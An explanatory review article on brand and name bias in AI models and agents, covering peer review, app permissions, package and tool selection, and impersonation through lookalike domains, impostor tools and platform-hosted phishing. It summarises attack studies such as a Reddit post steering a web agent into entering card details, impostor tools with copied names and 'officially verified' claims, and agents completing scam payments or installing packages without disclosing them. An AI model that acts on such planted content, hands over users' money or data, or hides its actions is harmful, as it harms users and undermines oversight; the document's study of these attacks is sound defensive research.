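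The scores also varied little with the quality of the papers. When the models read anonymous text without figures, their average scores for the different groups of papers stayed between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Scores this similar leave little room for favoritism to show. However, adding the figures raised Qwen's averages by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the scores were not completely fixed.

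*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) also reports a null result. Five open models read 200 papers on organ transplants and guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each belonged to. The author's affiliation had no significant effect on the guesses, though two models came close, with p-values of 0.054 and 0.08. The affiliations came from a ranking with the National Institutes of Health at the top and the Walter Reed Army Institute at the bottom. Models may know both names well, so the experiment may not have compared a familiar institution with an unfamiliar one.

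An average effect near zero can also hide larger effects that cancel out. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of the author's own unpublished documents. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times. On average, Gemini scored the Chen version only 0.05 points lower than the Sergey version on a ten-point scale, but it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. The names are ordinary, so the results don't measure the effect of fame, but they show that recent models can respond to a name in opposite ways on different texts.

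The anonymous versions used for comparison may not be fully anonymous. GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues had selected, and it stopped recognizing them only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after their training, with five possible authors for each. The models narrowed down the likely author better than people did, apparently from the choice of problem and how the paper framed it. If a model already associates an anonymous paper with a famous researcher, adding the researcher's name may change its score very little, and the experiment will underestimate how much the name matters.

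## App permissions, software packages and tools

Choosing software can give others access to a user's data, unlike recommending a news story or rating a paper. An agent may let an app read a user's contacts, add someone else's code to a program, or send a request to an outside service, and a familiar name might make it more willing to do so. The most direct evidence comes from studies of tool choice, where researchers have changed names and descriptions separately. For permissions and packages, researchers have mostly observed what models do with well-known software, which reveals little about how models would treat an unknown equivalent.

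### Permissions for famous apps

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could handle smartphone permissions for people. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 users in the United States and Britain. The requests came from 14 very popular Android apps, including WhatsApp, Uber and Spotify, and asked for access to the calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos.

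Of the 111 requests, 84 gave only the app's name and the permission. Six models that knew nothing about the individual users matched the majority's decision on 75% to 89% of these. The requests didn't explain what the apps do, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. These figures measure agreement with people rather than safety, because Groschupp and colleagues set no correct answer for requests without context.

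The other 27 requests described a situation. In six of them the app needed the permission for something the user had just asked it to do, and all the models allowed all six. In another six the request was clearly unnecessary. WhatsApp, for example, asked for the user's photos so that it could delete blurry ones, and Airbnb asked for the user's location during a search for a trip three months away. Here the models differed:

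| Who decided | Unnecessary requests denied, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 | 5 |
| Majority of users | 4 |
| Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 3 |

Individually, users denied only 55% of the unnecessary requests. Groschupp and colleagues suggest that the apps' good reputations may have led users to trust any request the apps made. For the models, they instead point to plausible-sounding justifications, such as that a booking app needs to know its user's location.

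Reputation may not fully explain the users' leniency either. The same people denied 60% of the requests that gave only a name and a permission, even though those came from the same set of apps and a good reputation should have helped there too. The unnecessary requests came with a stated reason, which may have persuaded some people, although the mix of apps and permissions also differed between the two groups of requests.

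GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 let WhatsApp use the camera for a video call but denied it access to the photos, so being well known did not get an app every permission.

A user's own trust in brands could also reach an agent through its instructions. Each participant wrote a short statement of preferences, prompted partly by a question about how they decide whom to trust. When given these statements, GPT-4o less often allowed something the user had denied (10.4% of decisions, down from 16.4%), but Mistral did so more often on the unnecessary requests (8.8%, up from 4.4%). Groschupp and colleagues did not analyze how many statements mentioned an app's reputation, so it is unclear whether brand trust contributed to these changes.

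### The experiment that would isolate fame

All 14 apps were famous, and the study never tested the same request under a different app name, so it can't show whether fame made the models more lenient.

Replacing a familiar app's name with an invented one in the shortest requests would not be enough to isolate the effect of brand familiarity. A model can use the name "Uber" to infer that the app has to find its passenger, but it can't infer an app's purpose from an invented name. If the model denied the invented app access to the user's location, the reason might be the app's unknown purpose rather than its unfamiliar brand.

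A better experiment would describe the app's function in every request and keep the description, permission and situation the same. Only the name would change, between a famous app, a real but obscure one and an invented one, all of the same kind. Half the requests would be necessary and half unnecessary, with the effect calculated separately for each half:

name effect = share allowed under the famous name − share allowed under the invented name.

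Suppose a model allows 98% of necessary requests under either name, but allows 30% of unnecessary ones under the famous name and 10% under the invented name. The effect is zero for necessary requests and 20 points for unnecessary ones, so the agent would be giving the app access it shouldn't have because of its famous name. If the effect were on necessary requests, new apps would stop working because the agent refused them permissions they need. Adding a famous app with a poor privacy record would help separate the effect of recognition from that of reputation. The same design would suit decisions about approving a supplier or giving a service access to an account.

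### Identity, authority and labels

Some related experiments do not test the effect of fame. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines whether an agent that delegates work gives a helper agent more authority because of the model brand the helper displays.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested how models respond to a claim from an authenticated identity that also holds delegated authority. When the claim was false, this kind of source raised the rate at which Claude chose a protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points, and the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron by 33 to 38. The rates rose by similar amounts when the claim was true, so the models had become more willing to act on the claim but no better at telling whether it was true. A famous name could have the same effect on decisions about permissions, which is why the experiment described above needs both necessary and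 unnecessary requests.

The test combined identity with authority, so it can't isolate the effect of identity. In another experiment in the paper, cues about where a claim came from had no consistent effect. One cue lowered Nemotron's rate of acting on false claims from 50% to 0% but didn't change Claude's (0%) or Llama's (98.3%).

Labels can also affect how models judge security measures. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had models choose defenses against seven kinds of attack, including ransomware, and then evaluate different plans. The models evaluated a poor plan much more favorably when it was called "optimal". This is only suggestive evidence about brands, since "optimal" states outright that a plan is good, while a familiar name at most implies it.

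### Which packages models choose

Programmers build most software partly from *packages* or *libraries*, collections of code that other people have written and published. The packages a project needs to run are its *dependencies*. Their code runs with the rest of the program, so a flaw in one package can become a flaw in every program that uses it.

Models tend to choose well-established packages. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The answers used 87 libraries, including 47 third-party libraries that don't come with Python. The median third-party library had 6,962 GitHub stars, and 1,140 other projects depended on it. It was almost eight years old and scored 23 out of 30 on SourceRank, a measure of quality and development activity.

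As with popular brands, these figures don't show that popularity caused the choice. Showing that would require comparing the chosen libraries with suitable alternatives that the models didn't choose.

Unnecessary use of a popular library is stronger evidence of a bias. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Twist and colleagues in which eight models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases. It also describes a survey by Ong and Vikati, who sent 2,430 open-ended prompts to three versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between two of the versions, the agent switched completely from recommending one database library, Prisma, to recommending another, Drizzle. Popularity alone can't easily explain such an abrupt change, which resembles the shifts in brand preference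 that post-training can cause.

Claims about a package's popularity can also mislead a model. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), adding text such as "12k+ GitHub stars" lowered the accuracy of models' recommendations by 8.0% to 25.5%. The prompt stated the popularity, so this doesn't test whether models favor names they remember.

Coding agents working on real projects use a much wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, analyzed 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and found that the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. They contrast this with models' narrow preferences on self-contained tasks, and suggest that having a whole project to work with encourages more variety.

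The variety may reflect the projects more than the agents' preferences. An agent working on a project that already uses an obscure library has a good reason to keep using it, whatever it would have chosen for a new project. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency. When agents did add dependencies, they chose widely, with 1,119 different packages among 2,128 additions, but much of that variety came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects.

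Lulla and Zhang point out that a coding agent can install a package without mentioning it in its reply, so the user may not learn of the choice until a later security audit or license check. They plan to measure how completely and accurately Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex disclose the packages they add.

### Popular packages and known vulnerabilities

Even a reputable package can have unsafe versions. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) looked for versions with vulnerabilities that were already public when an agent or a person proposed using them in a pull request. They drew on the same collection of pull requests as Twist and Zhang but included more programming ecosystems.

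| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices for which a safe version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |

Across all their changes, the agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. Singla and colleagues caution that agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task.

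Parametric knowledge may explain part of the difference. A model may reproduce the version of a package that was common in its training text, and researchers may have since found flaws in that version. A large share of the fixes required a major upgrade, which fits this explanation because it suggests that the versions the agents chose were often far out of date. Singla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

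They did not analyze popularity either, so their results don't show whether well-known packages are safer. A widely used package may have more people finding and repairing its flaws, but also more publicly reported flaws than an obscure package that nobody has examined. The libraries in the Stack Overflow experiment were popular and well maintained, but Latendresse and colleagues did not check them for vulnerabilities. An agent that relies on a package's name would therefore still have to check the version and make sure the name isn't an imitation.

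### Choosing among equivalent tools

Agents use outside services through *tools*, such as one that returns a weather forecast or one that sends an email. When several tools could do a job, the agent usually sees only each tool's listing, not the program behind it. The listing gives the tool's name, a description, and the parameters, which are the fields the agent must fill in. The agent has to judge the tool by this text and by what it already knows.

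Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five real tools that did the same job, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its tools could handle. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. To measure how uneven the choices were, they used the formula

δ = ½ · Σ |P_i − 1/K|.

Here K is the number of tools, P_i is the share of choices that went to tool i, and the sum runs over all the tools. If an agent picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, δ is ½ · (0.4 + 4 · 0.1), or 0.4. That means 40% of all its choices would have to move from the favored tool to the other four to make the split even.

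The average δ over the ten groups ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five of the seven models largely favored the same tools, as Khan and colleagues found with news outlets. An even split is the right standard only if the services are equally reliable.

### How much the provider's name adds

To find out what drove the choices, Blankenstein and colleagues altered parts of the listings and measured how much the split between tools changed. Replacing the descriptions and parameters with random text moved about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices to other tools. Swapping only the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved about 34%. Replacing the names with random characters, or swapping them within a group, had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-3.5 was also more sensitive to descriptions than to names.

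This suggests that a provider's name usually matters less than what its listing says, though particular names could still have a strong effect. In some groups, swapping the descriptions made almost no difference, so the preference must have depended on something else in the listing, possibly the name. Replacing a name with random characters also removes any hint it gives about what the tool does, so even the small effects of names don't come purely from the provider's reputation.

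Familiarity itself can make a model choose a tool more often. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one tool for identifying languages. The tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, with nearly all of the increase in the first third of the training. That was still below the 20% expected from an even split among five tools. The text repeated the tool's description as well as its name, so the model may have become familiar with the whole listing.

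Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested each part of a listing separately. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting applications to tools from independent developers. Each tool belongs to a server, and the server's name is the closest thing in the listing to a provider's name. Li and colleagues gave five models tools that differed only in the server name, tool name, description or parameters. They then estimated the effect of that difference separately from the effect of the tool's position:

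P(tool i) = e^(β·x_i + γ_i) / Σ_j e^(β·x_j + γ_j).

In this formula, x_i is 1 if tool i has the first version of the text and 0 if it has the second. β measures how much the first version increases the model's tendency to choose a tool, and γ_i measures the effect of position i on that tendency. The denominator sums the same expression over every tool j on the list.

With three tools to choose from, the median size of the reliable effects was 1.48 for server names and 3.82 for parameters. If position didn't matter and only one of the three tools had the favored version, models would choose that tool 69% of the time with an effect of 1.48 and 96% of the time with an effect of 3.82, compared with 33% by chance. But only 19 of the 29 estimates for server names were reliable, and 6 of the 29 for tool names. When models chose between two tools for placing an order that differed only in a name,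 all five chose whichever came first at least 92% of the time.

The parameters mattered because they indicated whether a tool suited the request. Renaming an email's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%, probably because the new name suggested an ID number rather than an address. Renaming it "receiver" had much less effect.

Most of the server names were generic, such as "email-server" and "message-server", so most of the results don't measure a provider's fame. A few comparisons did involve famous products. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred a tool called "send_email" to one called "send_gmail", and the other three models had no reliable preference. Gmail's fame evidently didn't help, perhaps because the name suggests a tool that works only with Gmail accounts. GPT-5.4 mini nearly always chose "github-server" over "pygithub-server",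 while Gemini usually chose "pygithub-server", but neither name shows that GitHub runs the server.

To measure the effect of fame properly, an experiment would have to put a well-known provider's name and an unknown one on identical listings for the same service. Monaco and colleagues used this method with product pages.

### Claims of popularity and requests for data

A provider without a famous name can still claim to be popular. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) added praise to tool descriptions and had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools. Calling a tool popular among developers increased its share of choices by 18 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini. Combining four kinds of praise increased it by 44 and 43 points, respectively. When the praised tool's known capacity was too small for the job, GPT-5.4-nano still chose it 51% of the time,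 up from 16% without the praise.

Wang also tested tools that asked for access to data they didn't need. Praise increased how often the models chose these tools by at most 3 points, which suggests that the models gave more weight to the unnecessary access than to the tools' claimed reputation. However, the user's request stated that the task required no personal data. Most people who ask for a weather forecast don't say that, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would have chosen without the reminder.

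## Impersonation of trusted names

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a 2026 case in which the top advertisement in a Google search for a television on wheels led to an online shop calling itself ALDI, after the supermarket chain. The shop's web address was unrelated to ALDI's, its trust seals came from no known issuer, and the real ALDI didn't sell such a television. An agent that associates ALDI with low prices and reliable service could lose its user's money in such a shop, even if those associations are accurate.

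Recognizing a name doesn't tell an agent who is using it, because anyone can put a name on a page, in a web address or on a piece of software. *Ownership verification* means checking, from evidence other than the name, that whoever uses the name is entitled to it. A famous name helps an impostor if the agent recognizes it and then skips this check. But an agent that never checks can also be fooled by a fraud that uses an unfamiliar name, so a successful fraud doesn't prove that fame played a part.

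### Domains that resemble a brand's

A web address contains a *domain*, such as example.com, which a person or company registers. Impostors register misspellings of well-known domains, or add an ordinary word to a brand's name. Brands also register similar domains, to keep them from impostors or to launch a product. Google, for instance, owns google-web.com. A reader can therefore recognize the brand a domain evokes, but can't tell from the text who owns it. Public registration records, known as WHOIS, often name the owner, although some owners use a privacy service to conceal their identity.

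In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) tested four models on 36 brands that are frequent targets of phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted party to obtain passwords or other private information. They first asked each model to list 50 domains belonging to a brand. From memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 82% of its answers correct on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 54%. Sonnet 4.6 was completely right about some well-known brands but made up domains for others, such as the network company Fastly.

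The models then had to name the brand associated with each domain in a set that mixed genuine domains with impostors. For impostor domains, the correct answer was the imitated brand, so the task tested whether the models recognized the brand rather than whether they knew who owned the domain. From memory, they were right 62% to 89% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could look up registration records, its accuracy on impostor domains fell from 70% to 12% because it named whoever had registered the domain instead of the imitated brand.

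The third task was to say whether a particular domain belonged to a particular brand. Mashood and Nabeel used up to 50 genuine domains and 50 others for each brand, and scored the answers with

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of genuine domains that get a "yes". The average F1 across brands (macro-F1) was between 0.18 and 0.37 when models answered from memory, and between 0.77 and 0.86 when they had registration records.

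A low F1 could mean that a model accepts impostors' domains or that it rejects genuine ones. The results for three of the models show that they mostly rejected genuine ones:

| Model | Genuine domains accepted, from memory | Other domains accepted, from memory | Genuine domains accepted, with records | Other domains accepted, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 0.5% | 79.2% | under 0.1% |
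| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | under 0.1% | 67.1% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8% | 4.3% | 75.8% | 0.4% |

This is evidence against the idea that models trust any domain containing a famous name. When unsure, they usually answered "no". A security filter that relied on their memory would rarely approve an impostor's domain, but it would treat most of a brand's lesser-known domains as suspicious.

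The test was easier than real use in some ways. The domains that didn't belong to the brand included popular, unrelated websites, which are easy to reject. Mashood and Nabeel also identified the genuine domains largely from registration records, so a model that could look up those records could see much of the evidence behind the answer key. The model was also told in the question to consider ownership, which an agent making a purchase would have to think of doing on its own.

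### Handles and login addresses

Models also transfer an outlet's reputation to its web address and social media handles. Khan and colleagues found that many models ranked news outlets similarly whether they were given the outlets' names or these other identifiers. The main exceptions were identifiers that didn't look much like the name. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano's preference for Associated Press Fact Check was much weaker when the model was given the outlet's X handle or the address of its X page (51% for both), but not when it was given the address of the outlet's website.

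If models connect an identifier to a reputation by resemblance, an impostor could exploit this by choosing an identifier that resembles a trusted name. Khan and colleagues warn of this risk. Their experiment shows that a reputation can spread from one form of a name to another, but it tested only genuine identifiers, so it doesn't show that models would give a counterfeit handle the same trust.

A model can also send someone to the wrong address when no impostor is involved. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test in which the security company asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to accounts with 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. An impostor could register one of the unused domains and wait for visitors.

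Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, found that 34% of the distinct domains in the answers didn't belong to the brand. It concludes that more than one in three users could end up on such a site, but the figure doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. If a model gave the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of the distinct domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers.

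Credit unions, regional banks and other smaller brands fared worse than global ones, and Netcraft attributes this to the smaller brands' rarity in training data. Their customers face a greater risk because a model is more likely to invent an address it hasn't learned.

### Safety claims inside a domain name

Anyone who registers a domain can put a claim in its name, such as that the site is safe or official. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) tested whether such claims affect models that screen domains for security threats. They created domains containing misspelled versions of 64 brand names, mostly those of technology and software companies, and collected 622,080 judgments from five models. The models decided whether to raise an alert based only on the domain and, in some settings, the brand's name and official domain.

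Adding any text to a domain can change a model's judgment, so Chiba and colleagues compared each claim with a control word or phrase of the same length. Controls for phrases denying a danger denied something harmless instead. The effect of a claim is

change in alerts = alert rate with the claim − alert rate with the control.

The table gives this change in percentage points. The wording of the task and the position of the claim were the same in both columns.

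| Model | Claims of safety, official domain supplied | Claims of official status, no brand or domain supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −45.3 | +65.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −32.7 | +5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −23.8 | +18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.2 | +17.0 |

Llama flagged 90.2% of the imitation domains with control phrases but only 44.8% of those with safety claims. In the same setting without added text, it flagged every imitation domain and none of the official ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the weakness. The prompt gave the brand's official domain, which differed from every imitation. Gemma 3 27B had the same information and flagged all the imitations, with or without the claims.

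Wording the task differently increased the 45.3-point drop to 57.3 points for Llama, even with the official domain supplied. Claims of official status tended to have the opposite effect when the model had no brand or domain for comparison, perhaps because it associated such words with fraud. When Llama had the official domain, these claims made much less difference.

The measured effect also depended on the control. In one setting, a phrase denying a danger reduced Llama's alerts by 73.4 points compared with neutral text of the same length, but increased them by 2.3 points compared with a phrase denying something harmless. The claim of safety therefore did not cause most of the apparent reduction.

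These comparisons show that an impostor's description of itself can influence whether it is judged dangerous. They don't measure the effect of the brand's fame, because the claim and the control always accompanied the same misspelled brand. The researchers used invented domains with no websites behind them, so the results aren't success rates for real attacks.

### Reputation borrowed from a platform

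An impostor can also benefit from a well-known name without imitating its owner's web address. Platforms such as Google Sites and Reddit let almost anyone publish under the platform's own domain. Netcraft reports that when someone asked the search engine Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the first link led to a fake page on Google Sites. Looking up the domain's registration would confirm that Google owns it but not identify the author of the page.

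In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how 11 models handle malicious links in email. A language model wrote the text of the test's 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. The phishing emails contained real malicious links, chosen partly because they were on platforms that models associate with legitimacy, such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages. With only a minimal instruction, the models approved 43% of the phishing links on average.

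The share of phishing links that models approved depended heavily on the developer's standing instructions. Across six general sets of instructions, the average approval rate for all models ranged from 7% to 55%, and GPT-4o mini's ranged from under 1% to 97%. The experiment didn't test the same email with its link on both a well-known platform and an unknown site, so it doesn't show how many approvals were due to the platform's reputation.

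One comparison hints at such an effect. In 73 of the phishing emails, the sender's address and the link used the same domain. Under the minimal instruction, models blocked 81.2% of these links and 54.9% of the links in the other emails. Many of those other links were on well-known platforms, whose reputations may have made them more convincing. But the two groups of emails also differed in their text, and some of the 73 also used hosting platforms.

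When the instructions told models to rely mainly on whether the sender's domain matched the link's, the pattern reversed. The models blocked only 43.1% of links with matching domains, but 84.6% of the others. A match suggests that the sender controls the linked site, but it doesn't identify the sender. Under these instructions, models also blocked many legitimate emails that linked to another company's service. On 100 such emails, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%.

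Models sometimes invented a reputation for a domain. Litvak retested three models on ten phishing emails that had already fooled them. The instructions asked, among other things, whether the domain was well known. The models approved nine, nine and seven of the links. GPT-4o mini called one impostor's domain "established". Grok 4.1 connected another, which contained Chevrolet's name, with the company's official dealer network in Brazil.

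The Chevrolet case is the clearer example of a famous name helping an impostor, because the model recognized the brand and then supplied the missing evidence of ownership itself. In the other case, the model invented a reputation for an unfamiliar domain. Litvak selected the ten emails because they had succeeded before, so they show how models can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

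*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing agents' trust in a famous platform. The researchers gave a web agent made-up private information and tried to get it to enter card details on a malicious site. The agent gave up the details in all ten trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none when it received the link directly. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on agents' implicit trust in established platforms.

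The difference is too clear to plausibly be chance, but it could have a cause other than Reddit's reputation. The Reddit post also contained instructions that the agent didn't receive when it got the link directly, and those may have persuaded it. Publishing the same post on an unknown forum would separate the two explanations. The agents date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

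### Tools with a copied name

Impersonation is also possible when an agent chooses a tool. The tool-choice experiments described earlier used legitimate tools that could all do the job, so a wrong choice mainly affected fairness or performance. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) studies cases where an agent might send a request meant for one provider to an impostor. The Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique within a server, but two servers can offer tools with the same name.

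The researchers gave five models a genuine tool for fetching and storing a dataset, along with an impostor's tool on another server. They varied whether the impostor's tool had the same name as the genuine one, the same description, and parameters that suited the task. Each model handled ten versions of the request five times in every condition. The table shows how often each model called the impostor's tool.

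| What matched the genuine tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and parameters | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Description and parameters | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name, description and parameters | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

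An impostor that copied only the name almost never succeeded. One that copied both the name and description succeeded only if its parameters also suited the task, which fits the earlier finding that parameters strongly affect tool choice. When all three matched, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user for clarification 94% of the time. This usually prevented the wrong call, but Claude still hadn't identified the right provider.

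With all three matching, the listings gave the models almost no way to tell the tools apart, and unbiased guessing would have led them to pick the impostor about half the time. The rates of 100% suggest that something else decided the choice, possibly the order in which the tools appeared. Half of the requests emphasized the trusted destination or the intended provider, but that didn't help three of the models.

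An impostor could partly make up for an unrelated name by adding claims of approval to its tool's description, much as it could put safety claims in a domain name. When the tool had an unrelated name and suitable parameters, adding words such as "officially verified" to the copied description raised its share of calls from 0% to 42% with Gemini, from 0% to 20% with Qwen, and from 22% to 50% with DeepSeek.

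The experiment demonstrates weak identity checks. It can't show whether a famous provider would be easier or harder to impersonate, because the genuine tool had a generic name and no famous company behind it.

Netcraft describes a real case in which someone published a fake programming interface that imitated one for the Solana blockchain, and promoted it with tutorials and sample projects. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. These findings don't establish whether a model chose the fake interface or whether Solana's name influenced the choice.

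### Whether fame makes deception easier

Agents can fail to check identities even when no well-known name is involved. *KC-Bench* (2026) tested customer-service agents for a shop, which were supposed to compare a customer's details with the shop's records before acting. The agents often missed obvious mismatches. They did no better when the customer's name and email address were completely different than when the two looked alike, so resemblance wasn't the cause.

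*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested nine agents on generated phishing emails that used only fictional organizations. Four agents detected fewer than 10% of these emails, and each of those four complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests. In another experiment, six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from older public collections, which shows that failures like these don't come from a general inability to detect phishing. But four of those six did much worse on emails that an automated system had adapted to their responses.

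Agents can also complete a fraudulent transaction that they would recognize as fraud if asked. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, in 26 languages, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. Each site showed a sign of fraud before the agent had to pay or hand over information. Depending on the model, agents completed the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites. When the researchers instead asked whether a site was legitimate, the same models identified 88% to 100% of the scams and wrongly flagged at most 9% of legitimate sites.

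DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the largest gap between recognizing scams and avoiding them. It recognized 98% of the scams when asked, but completed the harmful step on 35% of the sites. Some agents noticed a suspicious condition and continued anyway, treating the user's request as permission. One paid a $150 deposit for a rental even though the website stated that the deposit wouldn't count toward the price. The gap may also explain how models can reject most unfamiliar domains in a direct test of ownership and still be easy to deceive during a task.

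Fake versions of known brands are only one kind of scam, and Wu and colleagues don't compare them with the same scams under unknown names. Researchers could isolate the effect of fame by putting famous, obscure and invented names on the same fraudulent website, adapting the comparison suggested earlier for app permissions. The web address would have to be equally wrong for the famous and obscure brands.

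An agent may trust a famous brand more, which could help an impersonator, but it is also more likely to know the brand's real domain and notice that the impersonator's is different. The models that Chiba and colleagues tested could name the official domains of 54 to 61 of the 64 brands from memory.

In the page-ranking experiment by Monaco and colleagues, borrowed brands had an advantage over invented ones, which is partial evidence that a borrowed name helps an impostor. But the models were only ranking pages, not making payments or entering passwords. The researchers also changed the web address to match the borrowed brand, which removed the clue that could have exposed an impostor.

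## When a known name is good evidence

An agent that ignored brand names would be hard to fool with a borrowed one, but it would also lose information. Economists have explained why an established name can be evidence of quality, and their explanation also helps identify when it isn't.

### Reputation as collateral

A buyer can check some features of a product, such as a shirt's color, before paying. LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information*, drawing on a 1974 article by the economist Phillip Nelson, calls these search characteristics. Other features, such as whether the color survives washing, are experience characteristics, which buyers discover only by using the product.

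Nelson argued that even an advertisement with no facts is informative, because the firms with the best products gain most from advertising. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, objected that this is circular. In his account, buyers respond to advertising only because the best firms advertise most, which those firms do only because buyers respond.

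Their own explanation starts from what a firm would lose by cheating. They assume that no court enforces promises of quality, that managers place no value on honesty, and that once a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next purchase. Even then, a firm that sells at cost has no reason to be honest, because it loses no profit when its customers leave. Buyers who realize this will pay only for the lowest quality. To get anything better, they have to pay a premium that the firm would lose by cheating.

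Suppose the premium earns an honest firm a profit of H in every period, while cheating earns it G once and nothing afterwards. With an interest rate of r per period, honesty pays if

G / H < (1 + r) / r.

At an interest rate of 5% per period, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit from one period. A period in this model is the time until buyers need the product again. If they replace it every ten years, interest of 5% a year compounds to about 63% per period, and the limit drops to about 2.6 times. A reputation therefore protects buyers better when they buy a product often, like toothpaste, than when they buy it rarely, like a mattress.

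Competition leads firms to spend the expected premium on things that would be worthless without the brand, such as a logo, a lavish shop or a celebrity endorsement. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Buyers who see how much an advertisement cost can infer how much the firm stands to lose, so the advertisement doesn't have to describe the product. Klein and Leffler expect buyers to want this assurance most when a bad product would do the most harm. They note that generic brands had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin.

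A claim that costs nothing to make provides no such assurance. An invented clinical trial made language models more likely to choose unknown skincare brands, but it cost nothing to write, and a new seller has little reputation to lose if the claim turns out to be false.

When buyers rely on names, they also benefit indirectly. As Econlib explains, this reliance gives firms an incentive to supply good products, since a good record lets them charge more. If agents ignored names, firms would have less reason to protect their own.

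Real markets have fitted this theory only loosely. A report from NIST, the US standards agency, summarizes three studies that compared products' prices with their ratings in consumer testing magazines. The average rank correlation between price and quality was 0.36 for tests from 1960 to 1967 and 0.27 for those from 1970 to 1977, and the relationship was unstable even within a brand. These figures are old and concern prices rather than names, but they suggest that paying a premium often didn't get the buyer a better product.

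### How much a name should count

An agent has to combine what it knows about a brand with what it can see of the product. One standard method is to treat the brand's record as a number of extra reviews:

estimated quality = (k·m + n·x) / (k + n).

Here m is the average rating of the brand's products, and k is the number of reviews that this knowledge is worth. The product itself has an average rating of x from n reviews.

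In an invented case, one brand averages 4.4 stars and another 4.0, and k is 20 for both. Each brand offers a product rated 4.5.

| Reviews of each product | Estimate for the first brand | Estimate for the second brand | Gap |
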